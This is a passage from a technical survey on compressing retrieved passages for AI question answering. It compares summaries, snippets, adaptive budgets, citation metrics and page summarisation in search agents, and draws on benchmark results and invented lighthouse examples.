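Finally, covering more of the evidence doesn't improve the answers by the same amount. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of full passages from 5 to 20, recall on ASQA rose by 13.5 points, but the coverage of GPT-4's answers rose only from 41.3 to 44.4. If compressed passages brought the same small gain, the survival rate would have to exceed 41.3 / 44.4, or 0.93, for the answers to improve. A version of ChatGPT with a longer window scored 36.1 at both depths, so with that reader any loss would have been too much. These models date from 2023, and a current reader probably benefits more from extra passages. Compressed passages also contain less to distract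 it. The 0.93 figure is therefore mainly a reason to test the reader as well as the compressor.

### Why less text can give better answers

Information theory sets a limit on what a compressor can do. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, to text that a system compresses before any question arrives. If X is the original text, Z = g(X) the compressed text and A the answer, then

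I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Here I(A; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which X reduces the uncertainty about A. In the invented Valmory example, the passage gives the Port Dunmar lighthouse's date as 1911, and the summary gives it as "the early 1910s". If that phrase leaves four years equally likely, the summary has lost log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the answer, which a reader can't recover from the summary alone.

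The inequality also holds for a compressor that receives the question, as long as everything in Z comes from the text and the question. A language model can break that condition by adding a correct fact from its training. Such a fact may improve the answer, but no retrieved passage supports it.

Accuracy can still rise, because the inequality describes an ideal reader that uses all of its input, and real readers fall well short of that. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small open models summarise long documents with the question in view, then gave the summaries to GPT-4o. On LongHealth, a set of questions about synthetic patient records, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with summaries from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full records. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, its best result with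 summaries from models of that size was 97% of its full-text accuracy. The benefit of easier reading outweighed the lost information on LongHealth but not on FinanceBench.

Accuracy stayed about the same whether He et al. told the compressor models to write 3, 6 or 9 sentences. The size of the compressor had a much larger effect. On LongHealth, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were up to 3.1 times as accurate as models with 1 to 1.5 billion, and they also wrote shorter summaries. Between 3 and 9 sentences, a builder probably gains more from a better compressor than from a higher length limit.

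He and colleagues also estimated the information that a summary carries about its source, without using any answers. For a summary z of document xᵢ, a model computes how probable z is given xᵢ and compares this with its average probability over all N documents in the set:

information ≈ average of log [ p(z | xᵢ) / ((1/N) × Σₗ p(z | xₗ)) ]

A summary scores about 0 if it would suit any patient and log N, the maximum, if it suits only its own. Accuracy was generally higher when summaries carried more information per token. A summary can identify its document perfectly and still omit the answer, though, so a high score doesn't guarantee that it is useful for question answering. On FinanceBench, the score levelled off with compressors of only 3 billion parameters, so it couldn't help choose between larger ones.

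### The best possible trade-off

A compressor's score is easier to interpret beside the best score any compressor could reach at the same length. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) derives that limit for a fixed reader. It measures length by the rate, the average of compressed length divided by original length, so a compression ratio of 6 is a rate of about 0.17. It measures error by the distortion, such as the share of questions the reader gets wrong. The distortion-rate function D*(R) is the lowest distortion any compressor can reach with a rate of at most R.

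For a fixed reader, finding D*(R) is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with standard solutions. A compressor amounts to a table of probabilities, one for each text x and each shorter version m, and both the average error and the average length are weighted sums of those probabilities. Nagle and colleagues solve an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

D*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [ Dₓₘ + λRₓₘ ] }

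Dₓₘ is the error when m replaces x, and Rₓₘ is the relative length of m, both weighted by how often x occurs. For a given length penalty λ, the best compressor picks for each text the version with the lowest sum of error and λ times relative length. A higher λ leads to shorter versions, and maximizing over λ gives the value that fits the length budget R.

The calculation needs the reader's output for every candidate version of every text, so Nagle and colleagues could do it exactly only for tiny inputs. They began with strings of 4 to 10 binary digits and seven questions, such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. The reader made far more errors when existing token-pruning methods shortened the strings than when the best possible compressor did. Even on strings this short, the reader made fewer errors with the best compressor's output than with the whole string.

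The next experiment used ten short texts of at most 15 tokens, with four questions each, and shortened them only by deleting tokens. A 15-token text has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible versions. When the compressor had the question, the best possible compressor used about 70% fewer tokens than the full text and gave a much lower error. Without the question, the reduction was about 40%. Existing methods again did much worse, and even those that used the question did worse than the best possible compressor without it.

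This gap probably overstates the possible improvement. To find the optimum, Nagle and colleagues tried every version and kept the ones whose outputs best matched the reference answers. Some of the chosen deletions may push this particular reader towards the right answer by luck, and a compressor could not find them without the reference answers. For the longer texts in NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they replaced the full search with about 4,000 trials per text. At most compression rates, some existing methods then beat the estimated limit for compressors that don't see the question, so that estimate was too pessimistic, though a large gap remained for compressors that do see it.

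### Compressing with and without the question

A system that compresses passages without using the question can shorten each one once and reuse the result, but the details it keeps may not be the ones later questions need. The passage about Skerrin Point mentions an engineer, a storm, two heights and half a dozen dates, and a 17-word summary written in advance would have to leave most of them out. Petrov and colleagues list the kinds of detail most likely to be lost: exact values, units, timestamps, negations and rejected options.

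*AdaMem* tests fairly directly how much vector compression improves when the compressor uses the question. It compares two identically trained compressors, PISCO, which compresses each passage without the question, and OSCAR, which uses it. With 25 retrieved passages and a compression ratio of 16, the reader's output contained the right answer for 79.8% of TriviaQA questions with PISCO and 82.4% with OSCAR. On PopQA, a set of simple questions about single facts, the figures were 53.6% and 58.4%. OSCAR also scores passages for relevance, which may explain part of the difference.

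*EnComp* recommends compressing at question time when a system needs evidence selected for the question, source text that a person can inspect, and a reader model that doesn't need retraining. Most systems that use summaries or snippets fit that description. Compressing text in advance makes more sense when the questions are predictable, such as when users of a product catalogue nearly always ask about prices and sizes.

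### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A fixed budget gives every question the same amount of text. This keeps the length of the prompt predictable, but some questions need one sentence and others need facts from four passages. An invented pair of questions illustrates the cost. These are the reader's error rates when it receives one, two or three sentences:

| Question | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
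|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Hard | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Allowing two sentences for each question gives an average error of 34%. Allowing one for the easy question and three for the hard one uses the same total and lowers the average to 15%. The length penalty in Nagle and colleagues' formula produces this kind of split. At 10 points per sentence, the lowest sum of error and penalty is 20 for the easy question, with one sentence, and 50 for the hard question, with three.

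Nagle and colleagues proved that the best compressor that meets a budget on average does at least as well as the best one that must meet it on every question. They also adapted an existing token pruner to keep every token whose predicted usefulness passes a threshold, instead of a fixed share of the tokens. On the binary strings, this version made the fewest errors of any practical method and was the only one to beat the best possible compressor that works without the question.

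The simplest adaptive choice is how many retrieved passages to keep. For each training question, *AdaComp* (2024) finds the smallest number of top-ranked documents that lets a system answer correctly. It then trains a model to predict that number from the question and the documents, so the prediction can vary with the difficulty of the question and the quality of the search results.

*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) uses a language model's attention to decide how many documents to keep. Its compressor consists of the first 13 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one further layer trained for the task. It measures the attention from the question to each of 100 documents and to a short instruction placed before them. It then keeps documents from most to least attention, stopping when their combined share plus the instruction's reaches 95% or when the next document has less than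 1%. Training shifts attention to the instruction when no document is relevant, so the compressor can return nothing. It kept between 0 and 23 documents per question, averaging 7.5 on HotpotQA and 3.7 on PopQA.

The reader, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged these accuracies over five question sets:

| Evidence | Compression ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 documents | 1 | 42.3 |
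| Retriever's top 10 | 9.6 | 41.4 |
| Retriever's top 5 | 18.3 | 39.6 |
| AttnComp | 17.0 | 44.2 |

AttnComp gained 4.6 points over the retriever's top five at nearly the same length, but not all of the gain comes from adapting the number of documents, because AttnComp also ranks them differently from the retriever. Comparing it with a fixed top five from its own ranking would be fairer. The gains came mostly from questions that need several passages. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 19.6 with AttnComp and 15.5 with all hundred documents, but on Natural Questions it was 53.0 with AttnComp and 55.5 with the retriever's top ten. An adaptive length also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Provence, which keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold, averaged only 39.2 at a ratio of 8.7.

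The share of attention on the instruction can also help detect failed retrieval. Luo and colleagues define confidence as 1 minus that share. On HotpotQA, answers with confidence below 0.1 had an average F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.13, compared with 0.91 for answers with confidence above 0.9. Low confidence could trigger another search, which is likely to help more than a longer budget when none of the passages is relevant.

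A builder who needs a strict limit can fix the total and adapt how the passages share it. *AdaMem* does this for vectors. It standardises the passages' relevance scores ŝᵢ and gives passage i the share

aᵢ = B × exp(ŝᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ŝⱼ/τ)

where B is the total budget and τ controls how uneven the split is. The same formula could divide sentences. For twelve sentences and three passages with scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, a τ of 1 gives 9, 2 and 1 after rounding. A τ of 0.5 gives 11, 1 and 0, and a very large τ gives 4 each.

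OSCAR splits its budget evenly and was trained the same way as *AdaMem*, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the split better than the AttnComp results do. The split evidently matters more as the budget shrinks. The uneven split improved scores by an average of 3.4% at a compression ratio of 16 and 14.6% at a ratio of 64. Raising the ratio from 16 to 64 lowered TriviaQA scores by 5.3 points with the even split and 0.7 points with the uneven one.

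SARA, a system from Jin, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, varies the form of the evidence instead. It gives the reader the top passages as text and the others as vectors, much like the mixed arrangement of full and compressed passages above. Jin and colleagues tested it under fixed limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. LongLLMLingua, in the same test, is a token pruner that uses the question. QASPER asks about research papers, and QuALITY asks about long articles and stories. The scores are F1, in percent:

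| System and limit | QASPER | NarrativeQA | TriviaQA | QuALITY | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLLMLingua, 512 | 29.5 | 41.9 | 66.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| LongLLMLingua, 1,024 | 34.1 | 52.5 | 72.6 | 36.6 | 69.2 |
| SARA, 512 | 36.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 42.3 | 83.0 |
| SARA, 1,024 | 40.4 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 83.8 |

Doubling the limit raised LongLLMLingua's average by 5.4 points and SARA's by only 1.3. SARA's vectors already give the reader an outline of the passages that don't fit as text, so raising the limit helps it less. The gap between the two systems is harder to interpret because Jin and colleagues trained SARA's reader on the training portions of all five question sets.

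They also held the number of passages at ten and varied how many stayed as text. F1 was 38.5 with one passage as text and 41.6 with eight, and it fell slightly with nine.

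## Prompting a language model for summaries or snippets

The easiest compressor to build is an off-the-shelf language model with an instruction. The builder sends the model each passage with the question, and the model returns a shorter text. Gao and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023, using one prompt for summaries and another for snippets. Both prompts are a few lines long, and most of those lines guard against a particular kind of failure.

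### The summary prompt

ChatGPT received one passage at a time, with its title and the question, and had to summarise the passage in at most 50 words. Including the question keeps the model from summarising whatever is most prominent in the passage.

The word limit prevents summaries that barely shorten the source, which is a risk when the source has only 100 words. It also lets the builder plan for a worst case, since ten summaries take no more room than five full passages if the model obeys the limit. This may be why Gao and colleagues gave the reader ten summaries.

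Gao and colleagues let the model return "irrelevant" for a passage that had nothing to do with the question, and they dropped any passage it marked this way. Without that option, the model has to write something about every passage, and a summary with a forced connection between a useless passage and the question makes a convincing distractor.

The last instruction was "Try to keep all the important dates, numbers, and names". Most short answers are dates, numbers, or names, and string matching on ASQA and QAMPARI can miss them if the model rewords them.

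The prompt has no instruction to avoid adding facts or to keep qualifications such as "although the upper gallery stayed shut until 2006". A developer who reuses it should probably add both.

A harder problem is that the model sees each passage alone. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" A passage about Chris Columbus's birthplace may not mention the film, so the model could easily call it irrelevant. The ALCE question sets don't test this kind of multi-step reasoning, so Gao and colleagues' results don't measure how often the filter makes this mistake.

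### The snippet prompt

For snippets, ChatGPT had to extract "a useful span from the passage that can answer the question" or, again, reply "irrelevant". This prompt has no word limit and doesn't mention dates or names, which is reasonable because copying preserves everything in the span. But the span can omit important details, as when the earlier lighthouse snippet left out the 1871 opening.

The prompt also tells the model to resolve "coreference issues", meaning words such as "it" or "her son" that refer to something named elsewhere. Take this sentence from the lighthouse passage:

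> Thorne's son Edwin rebuilt it two years later in cast iron, which raised the light from 31 to 34 metres.

A model might resolve it like this:

> Edwin Thorne rebuilt the lantern room of Skerrin Point Lighthouse in cast iron in 1904, which raised the light from 31 to 34 metres.

The new version makes sense on its own, but it's no longer a quotation. The year 1904 isn't in the passage, and Edwin's surname is a guess. A program that checks whether each snippet appears word for word in its source would reject this one, even though only the surname is doubtful.

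Two methods reduce the need for rewriting. Gao and colleagues put the passage's title before each summary or snippet, which often names the subject. Li, Zou and colleagues number the sentences and have the model return only the numbers. A program then copies out the matching sentences with the document's title. This prevents the model from altering the text, though it can still choose the wrong sentences. References such as "it" and "two years later" also stay unresolved.

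### From a 50-word limit to a sixfold reduction

A 50-word summary of a 100-word passage halves its length, but Gao and colleagues report an average sixfold reduction on ASQA, to about 17 words per retrieved passage.

The filter for irrelevant passages probably explains part of the difference, though this is an inference. If a dropped passage counts as zero words, the average would be about 17 if a third of the passages were kept with 50-word summaries, or if half were kept with 33-word summaries. If the average covers only the passages that were kept, the model must have written far less than the limit. Snippets have no limit, but one sentence of a passage may well be around 17 words.

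A builder who applies the ratio of 6 to each passage would expect ten summaries to fill about 240 tokens. But if most of the reduction comes from dropping passages, ten summaries of the passages that were kept could fill 700.

### What the shortened text did for correctness

The main reader, also ChatGPT, answered 1,000 questions from each set using either five full passages or ten shortened ones. For comparison, the last two rows show its scores with the five best of a hundred passages, chosen using the answer key, and with no passages.

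| Evidence | ASQA (EM recall) | QAMPARI (recall-5) | ELI5 (claim recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 full passages | 40.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| 10 summaries | 43.3 | 23.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 snippets | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.3 |
| 5 best passages, in full | 48.9 | 37.0 | 21.3 |
| No passages | 38.3 | 32.9 | 18.6 |

Every score with shortened text is higher than with five full passages, but some of the gains are uncertain. Gao and colleagues ran each of these tests three times with different random seeds and worked examples. On ASQA, summaries added 2.9 points, and the standard deviation between runs was under one point. Snippets' 2.3-point gain on ELI5 is also well outside the variation between runs. On QAMPARI, however, the score with full passages had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, nearly as much as summaries added. The half-point gain from summaries on ELI5 could easily be chance.

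Answer length may explain some of the ASQA gain, since EM recall doesn't penalise extra text. The answers averaged 50 words with summaries and 40 with full passages. The QAMPARI lists also grew, from 5.0 entries with full passages to 6.7 with summaries and 7.2 with snippets. Their precision stayed at about 21%, so the extra entries were right about as often as the others.

The experiment changed the number and length of passages together, so it can't separate the benefit of more evidence from the benefit of less clutter.

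The gains are also small compared with what better ranking could achieve. Giving the model five well-chosen passages in full raised its ASQA score by 8.5 points and its QAMPARI score by 16.2. On both QAMPARI and ELI5, ChatGPT scored higher with no passages than with the retriever's top passages, whether full or shortened. On QAMPARI, this was partly because it listed 17 entries per question. Its answers without passages came from training and had little support in the sources, so they would be a poor basis for a system that has to cite its evidence.

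These results come from a March 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from summaries or snippets. Gao and colleagues published their code with configuration files for the summary, snippet and full-text methods, so developers can repeat the comparison with a current model.

### Exceptions to the "universal trend"

Gao and colleagues describe a "universal trend" for summaries or snippets to improve correctness. This is true only in the sense that, for every model they tested with shortened text, at least one of the two methods beat full passages on each question set. Summaries alone did not always beat full passages.

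The appendix covers four open models from 2023: LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-33B, Vicuna-13B and Oasst-33B. Their windows held about 2,000 tokens, enough for only three full passages. On ASQA, summaries helped all four. Vicuna-13B had the largest gain, from 31.9 to 43.2, which put it level with ChatGPT. On ELI5, all four got worse with summaries and better with snippets:

| Model | Claim recall, 3 full passages | Claim recall, 10 summaries | Claim recall, 10 snippets | Words per answer, full passages | Words per answer, summaries | Words per answer, snippets |
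|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 63 | 33 | 60 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.0 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 70 | 33 | 77 |
| LLaMA-33B | 6.2 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 60 | 26 | 53 |
| Oasst-33B | 9.5 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 68 | 32 | 70 |

Vicuna's claim recall, answer length and ROUGE-L score all fell by half, as one would expect if about half of its answers were blank and the rest were much as before. The prompts may have exceeded the models' context windows. Ten summaries at the 50-word limit are as long as five full passages, so with two worked examples of the same size they would come to about 2,100 tokens, more than these models could take. ChatGPT's context window was twice as large, and its answers from ELI5 summaries were of normal length.

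This explanation is an inference from averages, and confirming it would require checking the individual answers. If it's right, the drop came from an overly long prompt and isn't evidence about the quality of the summaries. Either way, a builder who sees answers get much shorter after changing the compressor should check for empty outputs first.

### Citation recall and precision

ALCE was mainly a benchmark for citations. The reader has to cite up to three passages for each statement, and TRUE, the entailment model also used to measure claim recall, checks whether they support it. Let s be a statement, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(text, s) TRUE's output, which is 1 if the text supports s and 0 if it doesn't.

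Citation recall measures whether the cited passages together support the statement:

citation recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C joined together, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the others support it without c:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation's precision is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

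Suppose a reader writes "Skerrin Point entered service in 1871 and Inch Rock in 1902" and cites the three full passages about Valmory's lighthouses from the earlier example. Passage 1 gives the date for Skerrin Point and passage 2 the date for Inch Rock, so together they support the statement and citation recall is 1. Neither is enough alone, but removing either would leave the statement unsupported, so both citations score 1. Passage 3 is about Port Dunmar, so its citation scores 0 and precision is 2/3. If the reader had cited only passage 1, both recall and precision would be 0.

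Human annotators agreed with the automatic recall verdict for 85.1% of statements and with the automatic precision verdict for 77.6% of citations. The precision verdict is less reliable because the entailment model can't recognise partial support. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant.

With ChatGPT as the reader, the scores were:

| Evidence | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | QAMPARI recall | QAMPARI precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
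|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 full passages | 73.6 | 72.5 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| 10 summaries | 68.9 | 61.8 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 51.5 | 48.2 |
| 10 snippets | 65.3 | 57.4 | 22.9 | 24.9 | 50.4 | 45.0 |

The losses on ASQA are much larger than the variation between runs. On ELI5, where the scores with full passages varied by more than four points, only the drop in precision with snippets looks at all convincing. Both scores rose on QAMPARI, where each statement is a single list entry, such as a film title, so the reader needs to match only one short fact to one passage. A summary that omits most of the other names probably makes that easier.

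### How a reader miscites text it saw only in part

The citations refer to passages in the original collection, so the entailment model checks each statement against the full passage even if the reader received only a summary. A statement can therefore be fully faithful to the summary and still fail the check.

The summary of the Skerrin Point passage ended with "has admitted visitors since 1994". A reader might then write "Visitors have had access to the whole tower since 1994" and cite the passage. But the full passage contradicts this by mentioning the closed gallery, which the compressor left out. A similar error occurs when the summary contains an invented detail that the reader repeats, or when the summary is so brief that the reader fills in missing details from its training and cites the nearest passage.

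A model can also pick the wrong source more easily from ten than from five, but this seems to be a minor cause of the drop in citation scores. When Gao and colleagues gave a version of ChatGPT with a 16,000-token window ten full passages instead of five, its citation recall on ASQA fell by only 0.9 points and its citation precision by 1.5. When they gave the main version ten summaries instead of five full passages, recall fell by 4.7 points and precision by 10.7.

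Precision fell by more than recall, which suggests that the reader also added unnecessary citations. Several short summaries may state nearly the same fact without showing which full passage supports the whole sentence, so the reader cites two or three. Some of these citations partly support the sentence, and the metric wrongly penalises them, so the true loss of precision is probably smaller than the table shows.

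The open models' citation recall on ASQA instead rose with both summaries and snippets, for example from 36.2 to 45.5 for Oasst-33B with summaries. These models cited badly to begin with, and shorter evidence may have made the task easier. Lost context seems to matter most for models that otherwise cite well, so ChatGPT's losses are the more relevant warning for current systems.

Choosing among several sampled answers can recover some citation quality. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers from full passages and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which raised citation recall on ASQA from 73.6 to 84.8. They used the same metric to choose and grade the answers, so the gain is inflated. In a check on 100 questions, human annotators measured an improvement of 4.6 points, compared with 8.6 under the automatic metric. Gao and colleagues didn't try this with summaries or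 snippets.

### Letting the reader reopen a passage

To make up for what summaries and snippets lose, Gao and colleagues also tested INTERACT, a method that lets the model consult the full text. The model starts with the shortened passages and takes one action at a time. It can check up to three passages in full, write one sentence of the answer, or stop. The full text stays in the prompt for only one action, to save space. Models tended to check passage after passage without writing anything, so Gao and colleagues forced them to write a sentence after each check.

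INTERACT lowered correctness on all three question sets. On ASQA, EM recall fell from 43.3 with summaries to 39.1 with INTERACT, below the score for five full passages. On the other two sets, Gao and colleagues combined INTERACT with snippets, and scores fell from 24.5 to 21.9 on QAMPARI and from 14.3 to 13.3 on ELI5.

They suggest that the full passages added little and that the models of 2023 weren't good at working interactively. The ASQA answers also shrank from 50 words to 34, so the reader may have stopped too early. Writing one sentence at a time without seeing most of the evidence makes it harder to notice which answers are still missing.

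On ASQA, citation recall rose from 68.9 to 73.4, almost as high as with full passages, and precision rose from 61.8 to 66.5. This supports the idea that missing context caused many of the miscitations. On QAMPARI, both citation scores fell slightly, and on ELI5, recall fell and precision didn't change.

### Twenty passages without compression

A longer context window is another way to give the reader more evidence. Gao and colleagues gave 5, 10 and 20 full passages to GPT-4, which had an 8,000-token window, and to ChatGPT-16K, which had a 16,000-token window.

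| Full passages | GPT-4: ASQA | GPT-4: QAMPARI | GPT-4: ELI5 | ChatGPT-16K: ASQA | ChatGPT-16K: QAMPARI | ChatGPT-16K: ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.3 | 22.2 | 14.2 | 36.1 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 36.7 | 23.4 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 18.3 | 36.1 | 26.4 | 15.9 |

GPT-4 improved with each increase in the number of passages. With more passages, ChatGPT-16K's score rose by 5.3 points on QAMPARI and 1.5 on ELI5, so the conclusion in Gao and colleagues' main text that more passages didn't help it holds only for ASQA. Both models had only one run per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

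The two models differed more clearly in their citations. When the number of passages increased from 5 to 20, GPT-4's citation recall rose on every question set (e.g. from 68.5 to 73.0 on ASQA), while ChatGPT-16K's fell on every set. A larger context window therefore helped only as far as the model could use the passages in it.

With 20 full passages, GPT-4 scored higher on all three datasets than ChatGPT did with ten summaries or snippets. This comparison changes both the model and the form of the evidence, since GPT-4 wasn't tested with the summaries. But it was an early sign that a capable model with a long enough context window could answer more correctly with more passages, without the loss in citation quality.

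### Summaries and selected sentences at equal depth

The ALCE experiment gave the reader model more passages when it shortened them. Li, Zou and colleagues instead kept the retrieval settings fixed, so compression could help only by removing clutter. Their S2G-RAG system answers HotpotQA questions in up to four rounds of search, with six documents per round. After each round, a small model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identifies what is missing. The reader was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

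| Evidence kept after each round | Compression ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 39.5 |
| Prompted summaries | 2.6 | 36.9 |
| Sentences selected by number | 2.9 | 43.3 |

Summaries did worse than no compression, while selected sentences of nearly the same length did better. The system that selects sentences took 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 2.0 for the one that kept the full text, even though selection requires an extra call to the model.

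The system's design may explain some of the gap. If a summary drops a detail in the first round, the system lacks that detail when it chooses its next search, so one loss can harm several rounds. The sentence selector also receives a description of what information is missing, which helps it keep facts that connect one step to the next. A small model can probably choose sentence numbers from a list more easily than it can write a faithful summary, so a stronger summariser might narrow the gap.

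### Search agents and whole web pages

Prompted compression is now common in search agents, language models that issue their own queries, open web pages and decide what to look for next. A web page can be far longer than a 100-word passage. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens and sometimes a million. Everything the agent reads also stays in its context for later steps unless the system removes it.

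Many agents have a tool that opens a page and returns only the content relevant to a stated goal. NestBrowse, a system by Li, Wu and colleagues, prompts the model to locate the sections that bear on the goal, extract the evidence with as much of the original context as possible, and then write a concise summary that judges how useful the evidence is. *QUEST* (2026) and *G-ReAct* (2026) use nearly the same prompt.

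This amounts to asking for a snippet and a summary together. There's no word limit, and the evidence may run to more than three paragraphs. For a page of 64,000 tokens, that is still short, since three paragraphs of 100 words would give a compression ratio of about 150. The snippet keeps the page's exact wording, so the agent can quote it and check the summary against it.

Other systems use different instructions. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) requests verbatim or minimally edited excerpts. *SearchArt* (2026) has the model remove advertisements, broken links and navigation menus before it extracts anything. *VSearcher* (2026) requests a one-paragraph summary with no separate evidence. *RE-TRAC* (2026) gives Tongyi models evidence and a summary but gives GLM models only a summary, to match each family's expected tool format.

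NestBrowse reads a long page in segments. With each new segment, the model receives the evidence and summary so far and writes a combined version. This avoids repetition, but the model repeatedly rewrites early findings. If each pass kept 95% of the earlier details, a detail from the first of ten segments would have only a 63% chance of reaching the agent. Appending new evidence without rewriting the old would avoid this loss.

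Another risk is that the agent writes the goal before reading the page, so the goal may not cover a detail that becomes important several steps later. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by giving the summarising model the agent's earlier reasoning as well as the current query. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) reproduces the *Search-o1* instruction, which includes a fixed reply for pages with nothing helpful, much like ALCE's "irrelevant".

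An experiment in *QRAE* (2026) bears on the same problem, although its system selects chunks of text instead of summarising them. The full system re-evaluates earlier chunks as the search goes on. A variant that filtered results immediately after each search solved fewer tasks on two benchmarks and used more tokens and time, probably because the filter discarded evidence the agent needed later, so the agent had to search again.

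The choice of page-reading model also matters. In NestBrowse, Li, Wu and colleagues kept a 30-billion-parameter agent and changed only the page reader. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, accuracy was 24% with a 4-billion-parameter page reader, 35% with the agent's own model and 36% with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter agent whose training included writing page summaries averaged about 1.8 to 2.6 points more with its own summaries than with those of separate models, probably because it had learned what it would need from a page.

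### Agents without the page summary

Li, Wu and colleagues tested NestBrowse without page extraction, using GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 55.3% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from 71.0% to 40.0% on XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese set. These effects are much larger than any in ALCE.

Length probably explains much of the difference. In a separate analysis, the trained 30-billion-parameter agent had processed more text in total than its limit of 128,000 tokens after about 20 tool calls, when about 85% of the tasks were still unfinished. An agent that kept every page in full would have had to stop there, so page summaries still serve their original purpose of compression for this kind of agent.

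The effect was much smaller in Search-o1. Li, Dong and colleagues compared it with an agent that used the same model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but added the documents it opened to its reasoning without condensing them. Condensing raised exact match from 43.0 to 45.2 on HotpotQA and from 13.6 to 16.6 on MuSiQue, changed it by less than half a point on Natural Questions, and lowered it by 0.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions.

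Condensing helped most clearly on programming problems, where retrieving full documents lowered accuracy. The model solved 33.0% of the problems without searching, 26.8% with full documents and 33.0% with condensed ones. The difference is only seven problems out of 112. The two agents also chose documents differently, since the one without condensing first read short search results and then decided which pages to open.

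*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) reports less favourable results for page summaries. It tests three agent models with three harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's searches and return the text. The Tongyi DeepResearch harness has a separate model summarise each page the agent visits. OpenResearcher lets the agent browse the raw text. The CORE harness returns short snippets, which it selects by comparing the vectors of words in the query and the passage, without prompting a language model.

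On BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions over a fixed set of documents, GPT-5.4 answered 84.7% correctly with the summarising harness, 91.5% with raw text and 94.9% with CORE. Across three agent models and three question sets, the summarising harness came last in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, on a set of only 57 questions, Qwen3.8-27B answered 19 correctly with page summaries and 13 with raw text. Even the agent that Tongyi's developers trained for their own harness did better with raw text and with CORE.

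The harnesses also differ in other ways, so the summaries may not be the cause. With GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, each search through the Tongyi harness returned about 26,000 tokens, seven times as many as through OpenResearcher, and the agent searched less than half as often. A fair test would change only the page tool, as NestBrowse's did.

CORE also lets the agent reopen the text around a snippet, which is similar to INTERACT. This, together with a step that removes repeated snippets, raised the Tongyi agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 70.8% to 80.1%.

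## Training a model to select sentences

A prompted compressor works from a general instruction, which may not match what a particular reader needs. A builder who has questions with known answers can test what the reader needs by giving it one sentence at a time and recording which ones lead to the right answer. The builder can then use those records to train a small model that copies sentences instead of writing them. Xu and colleagues built one of RECOMP's two compressors this way, while the other writes summaries.

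### How RECOMP learns which sentence helps

For each training question, Xu and colleagues retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, split them into sentences and kept the top 20. They put each sentence, with its page title, in front of the question and had the reader, an open 20-billion-parameter model called Flan-UL2, answer. A sentence scored 1 if the answer was an exact match and 0 if not. One sentence with the highest score became the positive example. Up to five lower-scoring sentences became negatives, starting with those the retriever ranked closest to the question.

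A question provides no negative examples if every sentence scores the same. This happens when the reader model answers correctly whichever sentence it is given, or when no single sentence is enough. Xu and colleagues dropped these questions, which removed 46% of the training examples for Natural Questions, 56% for TriviaQA and 69% for HotpotQA, where one sentence is seldom enough.

The compressor is a dual encoder with 110 million parameters. It turns the question q and a sentence s into separate vectors, and their inner product, sim(q, s), is the sentence's score. For a positive sentence p and negatives n₁ … nₘ, training minimises the contrastive loss

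L = −log [ e^sim(q, p) / ( e^sim(q, p) + Σⱼ e^sim(q, nⱼ) ) ]

The fraction is the positive sentence's share of the total, so the loss is near 0 when the positive scores far above the negatives.

Take the question "In which year did keepers first light the lamp at Skerrin Point?" and three sentences from the invented lighthouse passage. The scores are also invented:

| Sentence | Reader's answer | Role | Score before training | Score after training |
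|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... keepers first lit its lamp on 3 March 1871." | 1871 | positive | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| "Some local histories date the first lighting to 1870 ..." | 1870 | negative | 2.5 | 1.5 |
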